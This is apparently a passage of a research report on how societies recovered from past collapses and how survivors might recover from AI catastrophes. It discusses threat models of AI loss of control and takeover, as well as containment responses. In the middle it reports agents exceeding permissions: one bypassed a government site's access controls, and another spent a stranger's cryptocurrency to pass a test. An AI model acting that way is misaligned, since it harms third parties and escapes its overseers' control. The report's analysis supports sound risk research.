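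The 2,500 years also measure how long societies took to grow the first time, not how long they took to recover. People rebuilding after a collapse usually have crops, livestock, tools and some memory of how a state worked, so they should need less time. In the three famous cases, farming continued wherever people remained. The figure would apply to a much deeper collapse, in which people fell back to simple villages and had no complex society left to copy or join.

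Wand and Hoyer found that every region went through crises in which complexity dropped sharply and later recovered, and that no region kept one continuous set of institutions throughout its rise in complexity. However, they looked only at regions that eventually completed this rise, which partly explains why they found recoveries.

The best example of a long setback is the Kachi Plain, in what is now Pakistan. It became complex early, as part of the Harappan culture, but from around 1900 BC people abandoned settlements and long-distance trade declined. Its complexity score didn't rise steeply again until about 1,400 years later, when the Persian Achaemenid Empire conquered the region in the middle of the first millennium BC. In Seshat, a conquered region takes on its conqueror's score, so this recovery may have owed little to the people who lived there.

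Later studies may agree with these results without adding much independent support. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative research on history, lists eight quantitative studies of social complexity, and six of them draw on the Seshat databank. A mistake in how Seshat codes early states would affect all six.

### Kemp's case that collapse often helped people

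Kemp has compiled a different kind of sample, a list of more than 300 states from the last five thousand years, with the dates when each began and ended. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) gives the number as 324. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer, Kemp and colleagues calculated how a state's risk of ending changes with age, and found that it rises for about the first 200 years and then levels off. According to the website Resilience, the 291 political units in Seshat show the same pattern, although an earlier study of 42 empires had found that age made no difference.

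Kemp (2025), in *Goliath's Curse*, puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years, and that of empires larger than a million square kilometres at 155 years. But he says most states did not end in societal collapse, which he defines as the rapid and lasting breakdown of government, economy and population together. This report's definition is less strict, requiring only one of the three to break down.

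Kemp argues that early states, which he calls "Goliaths", were closer to protection rackets than to the providers of order that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described. In his account, they arose where grain was easy to seize and store, where a few people could control the best weapons, and where subjects could not easily leave. Their rulers took more and more of what others produced. The resulting inequality caused corruption and rivalry within the elite, which weakened the state until it collapsed after a drought or an invasion that a healthier state would have survived.

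On this view, the end of such a state was often good for most of its subjects. Kemp reports that people ate better and grew taller after the Western Roman Empire fell. According to the Kirkus review of *Goliath's Curse*, his modern example is Somalia, which he thinks was better off without its dictatorship. He doesn't claim that collapse was harmless everywhere. A woman born in Roman Britain in 360 could have grown up in a prosperous market town and lived to see a country without large towns or money, while an aristocrat in southern France noticed little change except in who collected the taxes.

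The evidence from skeletons is hard to interpret. Height depends on childhood disease as well as food, and people who leave crowded towns catch fewer infections, whoever governs them. Mass death can also make the survivors' children taller. In the invented valley of 100,000 people, a famine that killed 30,000 would leave each surviving family with more land, and its children would probably grow taller. An archaeologist who measured only the skeletons in later graves would see the improvement but not the deaths that caused it. Better diets after a collapse are therefore good evidence of how survivors lived, but they cannot show that people as a whole were better off.

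The claim about inequality is plausible but largely untested by the data on state lifespans. Scheffer and colleagues found that states become more fragile over two centuries, and they call for research into the mechanism. Growing inequality could explain this pattern, but so could worn-out soil or a population that had outgrown its food supply. Researchers could separate these explanations only by measuring inequality in many states before they ended and comparing them with similar states that lasted. Norse Greenland, at least, does not fit the theory well, since Nelson and colleagues gave unequal access to food and land their lowest score just before the final shock.

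Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026), a review of Kemp's book, points out that 99.99 percent of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the historical record. Kemp knows this, but it is an awkward gap in a history of ordinary people. Kilian (2025), in *The Cost of Greatness*, finds the arguments generally persuasive but values the book more for changing how readers see the world than for the "absolute accuracy" of its analysis. A hostile column in Scoop, a New Zealand news site, accuses Kemp of stating superficial beliefs about human nature as facts, and rejects the idea of drawing lessons about humanity's future from its past.

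Kemp himself doubts that a future collapse would bring the benefits of past ones. He writes that the future of collapse "looks far grimmer than the past", because past collapses were regional and happened before nuclear weapons existed. There are now around 10,000 of them. He also lists engineered diseases, rapid climate change and uncontrolled AI as new dangers. Yet Kilian quotes him as saying that a deep collapse could also "provide fertile soil for democracy". The two claims are compatible if only the survivors would benefit. But the claim about democracy rests on regional collapses that people could often walk away from, and the differences Kemp describes make those cases a poor guide to a future collapse.

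### Base rates for population, states and technology

The evidence is best for population. The median regional downturn lasted about a century, and almost one in five lasted more than five centuries. Most populations were still below their starting level when the downturn ended, so a reasonable starting estimate for full recovery is one to several centuries.

These estimates apply to regions that had neighbours. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* notes that regional population changes in earlier studies often seemed poorly synchronised or averaged out across a continent, although it argues for some continent-wide cycles. When one region lost most of its people, another was often still well populated, and radiocarbon dates can't distinguish survivors' descendants from newcomers. If a disaster struck every region at once,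 the survivors would have to replace the losses through births alone, so regional recovery times are probably too optimistic for that case.

We can estimate how often states ended, but not how quickly they recovered. If the risk were the same every year, an average lifespan of 326 years would mean that about 26 percent of states ended in any given century. Nobody has compiled how long it took for a comparable state to replace each of them, and the individual cases differ enormously. After the Old Kingdom fell, more than a century passed before one king ruled all of Egypt again. Cahokia, a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people on the Mississippi, lost half its population within fifty years of the first signs of trouble. A little over a century later, people had abandoned the city and a large area around it, and nobody rebuilt it. The city of Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000 and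 did not pass a million again until the twentieth century, although kingdoms and empires that copied Roman institutions appeared much sooner.

These cases suggest that new states form within a century or two where people, neighbours and a model of government remain. If people had to start again from simple farming, Wand and Hoyer's figure of 2,500 years is the best available guide, but it is an average for regions that succeeded, so it can't be used to predict that any particular region will.

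There is no base rate for how fast societies recover lost technology, only examples. When the palace states of Greece collapsed around 1200 BC, people there stopped using Linear B, the script in which the palaces kept their records. They lost writing altogether, and Greeks recited their epics for centuries before writing them down in a new alphabet adapted from the Phoenician one. On Rapa Nui, nobody can now read the rongorongo script, although the islanders write in other scripts. To calculate a base rate, researchers would need a list of the skills each society used before its collapse, with the dates when people stopped using them and when, if ever, they resumed.

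## AI catastrophes that humanity would survive

Most recovery times for past populations and states come from regional crises, in which neighbours could send food or settlers, take in refugees, or invade. How well they apply to an AI catastrophe depends on what kind it is. A failed power grid, a pandemic, a nuclear war and a loss of control to AI systems would leave survivors in very different situations. After a loss of control, the cause might still be active while people tried to rebuild.

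### Extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment

People in the AI industry often express their fears as p(doom), a personal estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people can therefore give the same number but expect different futures.

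Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three endpoints: extinction, permanent disempowerment, and irreversible collapse, in which people survive but permanently lose the ability to maintain or restore a viable civilisation. A disaster that kills billions reaches none of these if the survivors can rebuild and still govern themselves.

Whether humanity can recover from a disaster is a separate question from how severe the disaster is. Two disasters could kill the same number of people, but one might leave the knowledge and organisation needed for rebuilding while the other destroyed them for good. A loss counts as permanent only if something keeps restoration impossible. Nothing made it impossible to resettle the central Maya lowlands, so by this standard their collapse was very long but not irreversible.

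The chance of avoiding all three endpoints after a catastrophe, Q, depends on how often they occur together. Suppose humanity has a 95 percent chance of avoiding extinction, a 90 percent chance of avoiding irreversible collapse and a 70 percent chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. If the endpoints are independent, Q is the product of these chances, about 60 percent. If they tend to occur together, Q could be as high as 70 percent, and if they never do, it is 55 percent.

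Q can fall even when outcomes improve. Suppose AI causes a catastrophe in ten of a hundred possible futures, and people recover in eight of the ten. A safety measure then prevents five of the recoverable catastrophes. Q falls from 80 percent (eight of ten) to 60 percent (three of five), although there are five fewer catastrophes and still only two permanent losses.

p(1 − Q) also covers only futures with a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki add a second term for endpoints that people reach without one, for example by gradually handing over decisions until they can't take them back. Evidence about recovery from collapse has little bearing on that term because those futures involve no collapse.

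### What RAND found about survivors

RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by considering whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate heating of the planet.

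RAND researchers concluded that nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, but they could not rule out extinction by disease. Deliberate heating with very powerful greenhouse gases could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study as saying it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in this.

The team thinks none of these could cause extinction by accident. To cause extinction, an AI system would need to have it as an objective, control key physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people, and be able to keep running without human maintainers. If it lacked any of the four, some people would survive.

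The study makes a reasonable argument that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors, but it is much weaker evidence that they would recover, because it examined only whether everyone would die. It considered three methods of causing extinction. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that the study gave no reason why a far more capable AI would limit itself to those three. The study also warns that a surviving population could still die out later, because it would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe".

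### Widespread failure of infrastructure

Electricity, communications, payments, transport and water supply depend on one another. AI could disrupt them if it malfunctions, if people use it in an attack, or if automated systems react to each other faster than anyone can follow. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two ways the damage could become widespread. In a cascade, one failure causes the next, as when a blackout cuts off the phones that repair crews need. In a common-mode failure, several services fail together because they share the same weakness.

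Common-mode failure can make backups much less useful than they look. Suppose each of three power grids has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, all three fail in the same year about once in a million years. If all three run on the same AI model and a fault in that model causes each failure, they all fail together about once in a hundred years.

At first the failure would stop services but leave most of the equipment intact. Nearly everyone would still be alive, including the engineers who understood the equipment. Deaths would depend mainly on how long the failure lasted. A city can get through two days without power, but after two months without pumps, refrigeration or deliveries, a large share of its people might have died or fled.

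In most survivable AI catastrophes, the cause would stop. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, classes runaway interactions between automated systems as accidental loss of control. These interactions end once somebody disconnects the systems. He recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange.

Dependence on AI systems could make people reluctant to switch them off. An operator may have the authority and the means to shut down a faulty system but no other way to run the port or hospital that relies on it. Maya reservoirs created a similar dependence in a model of Tikal, where stored water carried people through short droughts but left more of them in need when it ran out.

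There is little direct evidence of how far this dependence has gone. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international scientific assessment, mentions early findings that reliance on AI tools weakens critical thinking. Weaker critical thinking may affect how well people respond in a crisis, but these findings don't show that a power company couldn't operate without AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that governments should make resilience a core part of national AI strategy as AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) become part of the economy.

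### A pandemic made with AI help

AI could help cause a pandemic by doing exactly what a malicious user asked. It is hard to measure how much AI would help because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, better answers to written questions do not show that someone could carry out the laboratory work.

A pandemic kills people without destroying their property. Vermeer notes that even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Growing at 1 percent a year, 800,000 people would reach eight billion in about 920 years.

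The total doesn't show how scattered the survivors might be. If survival were random, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor on average, and more than a third of such towns would have none. If the survivors were instead the inhabitants of remote places that had shut themselves off in time, they would already live in communities with neighbours, tools and working farms. For the same death toll, the second group would have a far better chance of recovery. Most books would survive in either case, but a lone survivor would have nobody to learn practical skills from, so the second group would also be more likely to preserve those skills.

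An outbreak normally dies down as it runs out of people to infect, and survivors can adapt by keeping apart or becoming immune. The RAND study found that a pandemic could cause extinction only if a person or AI system then targeted the isolated communities. If an attacker kept releasing new diseases, survivors could no longer count on the danger passing.

### A war that AI starts or escalates

A war can escalate without an AI system starting it. Automated analysis may shorten the time leaders have to check a warning, and in a crisis one side can mistake an error for a deliberate attack. The RAND team considered three routes to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could build AI into its own nuclear decisions, false information could mislead leaders, or an AI system could gain unauthorised control. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that the full study treats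 the second and third as serious risks and doubts only that they would lead to extinction. In a separate essay, RAND researchers describe six ways AI could cause a major war and explain why it probably won't.

A conventional war would mostly damage the countries that fought it. A nuclear war would destroy those countries' cities and industry, and could also ruin harvests far away by darkening the sky. Survivors would live disproportionately in countries that weren't bombed, and the countries with enough food could help the others or shut them out. Billions could die even if Vermeer is right that people would survive the launch of all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads.

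The fighting would end when governments ran out of weapons or agreed to stop. An AI system that had helped to start it would not need to play any further part. The cold and hunger would last longer, probably for years, before easing. Until then, survivors would be vulnerable to new disasters, as the Rapanui were to smallpox after the slave raids.

### Loss of control to AI systems that keep operating

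Gruetzemacher takes his definition of loss of control from this year's International AI Safety Report. The definition covers AI systems that nobody controls any longer, where people could regain control only through enormous sacrifice or not at all. Humanity could still recover if regaining control were possible, but would otherwise be permanently disempowered, even if nobody had died.

A loss of control to AI might destroy very little. Most people could survive and keep their homes, libraries and skills, losing only the power to decide what happened next. How much they lost would also depend on how many people lost control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes loss of control by individuals, by organised groups and by the whole species, and points out that part of humanity can lose control while the rest keeps it.

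According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the February 2026 report found that experts disagreed widely about the likelihood of loss of control, and that current systems might show early signs of the relevant behaviour but were not yet highly capable of it. More evidence has appeared since then. By mid-October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases in which its agents acted without authorisation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). It had notified more than 100 organisations of such activity by 26 September (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*).

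In one case, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. Its written reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical, but it went ahead. In another, on 26 June, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency to finish a test. OpenAI did not discover the payment until September. The company says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring.

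These incidents are good evidence that agents sometimes exceed their permissions and that people can take months to notice. They are weak evidence about an AI system that resists recovery, since in both cases the agent was trying to complete an assigned task and nobody had to regain control of anything afterwards. The delay in noticing matters more for a survivable catastrophe, because a system that spread undetected for two months would be much harder to remove than one that engineers caught the same day.

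Trying to regain control could itself cause enormous damage. Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment and neutralisation. Containment cuts an AI system off from the computers, networks, power, factories and robots it needs, and neutralisation removes the threat before people restore any of these. In the worst class of incident, containment includes shutting down power and production, so people would cause the first kind of catastrophe themselves to end the fourth. If they turned everything back on too early, hidden copies of the AI system could start running again.

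Researchers have begun to study how to respond to a rogue AI. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers extreme measures such as a worldwide internet shutdown. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants playing senior American officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the scenario, the agents control robots and drones as well as water and power supplies.

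A takeover by a hostile AI system would not end on its own, but today's AI depends on power stations, chip factories and data centres that people run. The RAND study argues that if a pandemic killed enough people, this infrastructure "would almost certainly shut down". An AI system that had killed most of humanity would therefore soon stop working unless robots could replace the workers. Until they can, AI would probably keep operating only in catastrophes that many people survive.

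### How these shocks compare with the historical ones

The AI rows in this table describe plausible versions of each disaster, and the details could easily turn out differently:

| Shock | Speed | Area affected | Could people leave? | Could outsiders help or harm? | Did or would the cause persist? | Knowledge that survived or would survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapa Nui: loss of the forest | Centuries | One island | Hardly, once large canoes were gone | Neither, as far as anyone knows, until 1722 | Yes, rats and farming continued | Farming and stone carving |
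| Rapa Nui: slave raids and epidemics | A few years | One island | Some did, to Tahiti and Mangareva | Both | The raids stopped, but foreign control followed | Language and many customs, but not the reading of rongorongo |
| Southern Maya lowlands | Decades for a city, over a century for the region | A large region | Often | Both | Droughts eased, while wars continued in places | Farming, languages and the k'atun count |
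| Norse Greenland | About two centuries, perhaps with a quick end | Two settlements | While ships still came | Mostly help, through trade and land in Iceland | Yes, the cold continued | Nearly all of it, in Iceland and Norway |
| AI: infrastructure failure | Hours to weeks | Possibly many countries | Only to places with working services | Both, if some regions escape | Usually not | Nearly all, though some only in digital form |
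| AI: pandemic | Weeks to years | Worldwide | No, but some could isolate themselves | Few outsiders would remain | Usually not, without new releases | Most books, but many practical skills might die out |
| AI: war | Hours to years | The combatants, or the world if nuclear | To neutral countries, if those let them in | Both | Fighting ends, and its effects on climate fade over years | Most of it, outside the destroyed cities |
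| AI: loss of control | Hours to decades | Possibly worldwide | Probably not | Possibly no outsiders | Yes, if the systems resist | Perhaps all, but people might not be free to use it |

The AI disasters generally look faster and more widespread than the historical collapses. Norse families had generations to notice that summers were getting shorter, whereas an infrastructure failure could leave people a few days to find another source of water. A worldwide disaster would also leave people with no functioning society nearby to move to, which was the most important escape route in Greenland and the Maya lowlands.

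The prospects for recovery look better when it comes to knowledge. No past society kept nearly as many copies of what it knew, in as many places, as ours does. A script was easy to lose when only a few people on one island could read it, but a textbook with ten thousand printed copies would probably survive almost anything short of extinction.

The historical cases are most useful for infrastructure failure, a single pandemic and the aftermath of a war, because these shocks end or people can adapt to them. Past recoveries can give us a rough idea of how survivors cope once the worst is over, although survivors of past collapses usually had neighbouring societies.

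### An opponent that acts against recovery

The climate did not react when Maya farmers built reservoirs or when the Norse in Greenland moved to new hunting grounds, so people could observe it, change their methods and keep whatever worked. An opponent that adapts can respond to survivors' successes. If they restore power in one valley, a hostile AI system may cut it off or learn where to look for the next attempt.

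An opponent can stop a recovery that a constant hazard would only slow. Suppose a disaster destroys half of something people need, such as food production, and survivors can rebuild it at 2 percent a year. They reach the earlier level after about 35 years, or about 69 years if a constant hazard destroys 1 percent a year. If instead an opponent destroys anything above three quarters of the earlier level, production grows at 2 percent a year for twenty years, as in the first case, and then never rises again. During those twenty years, nobody could tell from the production figures that recovery was going to fail.

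Disease adapts to countermeasures more than a drought does, but less than an intelligent opponent would. Pathogens evolve, so a vaccine can stop working, but they do not plan ahead or target hospitals. Gruetzemacher's distinction between accidental and adversarial loss of control also depends on whether the threat can plan. Accidental failures need a quick reset, while an adversary may deceive the people trying to remove it.

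*Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that people could recover from a loss of control to AI only if they had systems at every relevant level that could absorb failures, reset and rebuild. Repair crews and emergency reserves serve this purpose after a storm, but a hostile AI system would have reason to attack them first, so counting them before the disaster could overstate society's resilience.

The large samples of past downturns don't help much with this problem because they show how often populations regained their numbers, but not whether an enemy was still attacking at the time. It would be more useful to compare peoples who recovered under hostile rule with those who recovered only after it ended.

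### Conquest and slave raiding as partial precedents

Many societies have faced opponents who acted against their recovery and who, unlike a drought, planned and adapted. Conquerors broke up governments, seized land and crushed revolts, and slave raiders returned to places where they had found captives.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* uses the German conquest of the Netherlands in 1940 to show how few deaths a takeover may require. The country of nine million surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. This ratio excludes soldiers killed in the previous several days of fighting, but even with them the toll was far below 1 percent of the population. The example supports the claim that people can lose control long before most of them are dead.

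The German occupation of the Netherlands is less discouraging about recovery, since the Dutch had their own government back in 1945. This was largely because foreign armies drove the occupiers out. Rapa Nui also depended on outsiders, because Peru ended its trade in captive islanders in 1863 after other governments protested. If AI systems controlled the whole world, no outside armies or governments would be left to intervene.

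Some peoples held out without an ally strong enough to free them. The Itza, on their island in the Petén, stayed independent for more than 170 years after Cortés passed through, protected by distance and forest. Maya languages and farming also survived centuries of foreign rule. Of the three famous cases, Rapa Nui is the closest to disempowerment, because its population recovered under foreign rule but its self-government did not. That loss need not be permanent, since the Rapanui can still press for more autonomy and Chile can grant it.

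Human conquerors had weaknesses that a hostile AI system might lack. They could not watch everyone at once. They quarrelled and died, and their successors sometimes changed their policies. They usually wanted labour or taxes from their subjects, so they had a reason to keep them alive, and the subjects had some power to bargain. The reply to RAND adds that an AI system in secure control would not need to hurry, since it could have billions of years to carry out its plans.

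Today's large AI systems need a working industrial economy and the people who run it, which makes them weaker in one respect than an invading army that can live off captured farms. Those people could strike, sabotage equipment or refuse to make repairs, as subject peoples have often done. Conquest is a fairly good precedent as long as this dependence lasts. It would be a worse one if robots could mine the materials, make the chips and maintain the power stations, because people would lose that leverage and no conquered people has faced an opponent that needed nothing from any human.

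## Whether an industrial society could rebuild

If people survived an AI catastrophe and no hostile system remained, they would have to restart power stations, steelworks and chemical plants to regain industrial capacity. Nobody has done this without an industrial economy elsewhere to draw on. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill cites Hiroshima as a sign of how well people recover. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people there and damaged or destroyed nine in ten buildings, yet some trains and water pumps were running within days, and the city regained its population within about a decade. But the rest of Japan could still send food, steel and engineers, and after a worldwide disaster there would be nobody to send them.

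### How many people would be left

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez wrote two long studies of this problem with funding from the Forethought Foundation. One estimates the chance that a collapse would end in extinction within about a generation, and the other the chance that industry would return. By collapse, Rodriguez means a failure of nearly all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and effective government at the same time, for more than six months. She considers three starting points:

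| Deaths at the start | People left at the start | Other damage | People left in the longer run | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Several tens of millions | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage and severe cooling | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage and temporary climate change | Probably tens of thousands, after further shocks | Fairly unlikely |

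The first row describes a much grimmer outcome than "exceedingly unlikely" suggests. If only 50 million of the four billion remain, the collapse kills almost 99 percent of the people who survived the original disaster. Rodriguez doubts that this would happen, because most of the experts she interviewed thought that some regions would keep their power and water running. If every region did fail, people would have a "grace period" of one to ten years in which they would live on leftover stocks, fight over supplies and learn to farm.

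Her long-run estimate is deliberately cautious. Between one and two billion people live by subsistence farming. If half of them died at the start and only a tenth of the rest kept their land, seed and tools, 50 to 100 million would remain.

Extinction is unlikely in these scenarios mainly because the survivors would be scattered. Suppose eight million people live in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez thinks a viable population may need only 100 to 1,000 people. In her view, extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

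As Rodriguez acknowledges, the calculation depends heavily on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there is a 5 percent chance that a single cause destroys every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5 percent however many groups there are. Local droughts and crop diseases would strike groups largely independently, but a long nuclear winter would harm many groups at once, and a hostile AI system that searched for survivors would be worse still. Groups might also avoid each other for fear of infection, which could leave some of them too small to last.

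### What people would still know how to do

Luke Kemp is less confident about survivors' skills. In an essay for Aeon (announced in CSER's *Civilisational collapse has a bright past*, 2019), he argues that a hunter-gatherer may have known how to live off the land, but people in industrial societies lack basic survival skills and can't explain how a zipper works. Groups and institutions now hold much of the knowledge that individuals once had.

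Rodriguez's own examples show how much local skill matters. The Franklin expedition's more than one hundred trained and well-supplied explorers became stranded in the Arctic and slowly died where Inuit hunters had lived for generations. Other expeditions starved in Australia and Florida, in much milder conditions than the Arctic.

More than a billion people can farm without much industry, but they are unevenly spread, so a collapse would be far more deadly in a large city than in a district of small farms. This would make rebuilding difficult, because the people most likely to survive would mostly not know how to run industrial plants such as refineries.

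The number of survivors affects rebuilding differently than it affects extinction, because rebuilding industry depends on skills that few people have. MacAskill considers a disaster that kills 99 percent of humanity and leaves 80 million people, about as many as were alive in 2500 BC. If one person in 100,000 can run a blast furnace, 80 million survivors would include about 800 who can, which is plenty to train others. Among 800,000 survivors there would be eight, possibly on different continents.

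Books could fill some of the gaps, and they can last for centuries in a dry climate. In her study of recovery, Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, including about 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. She expects survivors to relearn germ theory, crop rotation and basic chemistry from books, and thinks even the simpler measures would save many lives. Clean water, soap, latrines and a mixture of sugar, salt and water for diarrhoea need no industry.

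Written instructions have not always been enough to preserve a skill, though. Rodriguez mentions that builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete structures until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing in Rome. The Roman architect Vitruvius had described the ingredients of Roman concrete in a treatise that scribes copied throughout the Middle Ages. Rodriguez thinks modern books would prevent a loss like this, but a surviving text was not enough without people who understood it, had the materials and wanted to build that way.

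Small populations also tend to lose skills that people learn by watching others. Most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, and a craft survives because a few end up better. In a community with only a few potters or smiths, a generation or two may pass without a pupil who surpasses the teacher, and the craft declines.

### What they could salvage

Much of Rodriguez's optimism about materials comes from the scientist Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation from scratch. Survivors would not need to repeat every invention. The first accurate metal screws took two or three centuries of gradual improvement, but survivors could take one from an abandoned workshop and use it to cut more. In the 1980s a machinist built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal. During the Bosnian war, civilians generated electricity from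 rivers with car alternators.

These examples show that determined people can improvise individual machines. They are weaker evidence about industry as a whole, because the machinist could buy food and the Bosnians had factory-made alternators. Industry needs thousands of people who do not farm. Rodriguez thinks that one farmer on a well-run farm with simple tools and good crop rotation could feed five other people, as farmers did after Britain's agricultural revolution. That would free enough labour, but it requires fertiliser, blacksmiths and some chemistry, so farming and industry would have to improve together.

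Salvage also has a time limit. Wooden houses last for decades and skyscrapers for less than a century, although some iron and steel objects could survive far longer. People who began rebuilding within a generation would find working machines and former engineers, while people who began three generations later might find rusted machines and have to work out what they had been for.

### Coal and other fuels

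Writers on recovery worry about fuel more than any other resource. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that a rebuilt society would have to develop along a different path from ours because we have already extracted the easily accessible oil. MacAskill has the same worry about coal, and sees it as an extra reason to stop burning coal now. If little easily accessible coal remained, 80 million people would find it extremely hard to industrialise.

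Rodriguez thinks there is enough coal for at least one more attempt at industrialization. The North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850. It is a surface mine, so survivors could reach the coal without deep shafts. They would still have to strip away the rock above it by hand or with simple machines, and move the coal to wherever people lived. Shallow coal in one part of America would do little for survivors in Africa until ships and railways were running again.

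Other sources could replace only part of the coal. Charcoal burns hotter and is renewable, but making it takes a great deal of forest. Researchers fitted a traditional windmill with a generator and obtained more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. An average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours a year, so 80 million people would need about 64 million windmills to live as Europeans do now. An early industrial society could manage with far less energy, but it would need large amounts of heat from the start to make steel, brick and cement.

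Metals are less of a problem than fuel because earlier generations have already mined and refined them, and cities are full of scrap. Scarce fuel would probably slow a first recovery and limit where it could happen, but not prevent it. A second or third collapse would be more serious, since each rebuilt society would use up more of the easily mined coal.

### How long Rodriguez thinks it would take

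Farming began independently in several regions after the last ice age, but industrialisation began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. This may mean that industrialisation needs a rare combination of conditions, or it may mean very little, because British methods spread so fast that no other country had time to industrialise independently. Song China had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machinery centuries earlier, and some historians think it came close to industrialising. Others think no earlier society had Britain's combination of institutions, high wages, colonies and cheap coal.

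One case can't settle this, so Rodriguez treats industrialisation as a random event. In her best guess, a farming society waits 10,000 years for it on average, with a 90 percent range of 500 to 30,000 years. In a pessimistic version, the average wait is 90,000 years. She then estimates how much faster or slower things would go for people with our ruins and books:

| What would be different after a collapse | Multiplier on the speed of industrialisation |
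|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover tools and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 |
| All five multiplied together | 2.7 to 90 |

Dividing 10,000 years by these totals gives her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years. The pessimistic version gives 1,000 to 33,000 years.

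Rodriguez attributes most of the speed-up to institutions and values, but calls her estimate of their effect "very speculative". Without it, the combined multiplier ranges from 0.5 to 9, so a second industrialisation could take longer than the first. The estimate is also hard to apply to her scenario, in which people have gone back to hunting and gathering, because a society that had lost farming would be unlikely to have kept property law, dependable courts and the scientific method.

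The range of 100 to 3,700 years is too narrow even if the multipliers are right, because it is based on the average wait and leaves out how much the wait could vary. With a 30,000-year wait and the lowest multiplier, recovery would take about 11,000 years.

Rodriguez also puts the chance that people would eventually regain industry at 97 to 99.99 percent. Her figures match a simple model in which recovery and extinction are both random events. If industry takes R years to return on average, and natural disasters such as asteroid impacts would take E years on average to wipe people out, the chance that industry returns first is E/(E + R). She bases E on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, which gives at least 870,000 years. If R is 30,000, the chance is 870,000/900,000, or about 97 percent.

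This formula assumes that industry has the same chance of returning every year for as long as people exist. It ignores the possibility that lost fuel or a damaged climate would make industry impossible, which is what the sceptics fear. It is therefore a good argument that natural extinction probably wouldn't cut a recovery short, but it does little to show whether a recovery would begin. Rodriguez published the study as an unfinished draft from 2019 and 2020 and warned that parts of it were probably wrong. She had since come to think permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for a very long time.

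### From foraging to factories in 5,000 years

Florian Jehn reaches an estimate of a similar order of magnitude by a different method. *How long until recovery after collapse?* divides the path from foraging to modern industry into three stages, and Jehn takes a typical length for each from a different body of evidence.

Jehn estimates that foragers would take about 2,000 years to become settled farmers, roughly the time between the first attempts at farming in the Near East and established agriculture there. Early farmers would then take about 2,500 years to build something like medieval England, a figure that comes from Wand and Hoyer's work on the growth of complexity. Moving from there to an industrial economy would take about 500 years. Jehn found no study of this last stage, so he dated its start to around 1500, when the share of European workers in farming began to fall. The total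 is 5,000 years, and a simulation that varies the length of each stage gives a range of 3,400 to 8,500 years.

The real path took longer. More than 11,000 years passed between the end of the last ice age, about 11,700 years ago, and the start of industrialisation, less than 300 years ago. Jehn's stages omit some periods, such as the time farming villages existed before Wand and Hoyer's climb began. Kemp told The Great Simplification (2025) that intensive farming came on average about 3,000 years before the first states, which is longer than Jehn's second stage. Jehn says that no society has followed his combined path and that his estimate assumes good conditions throughout.

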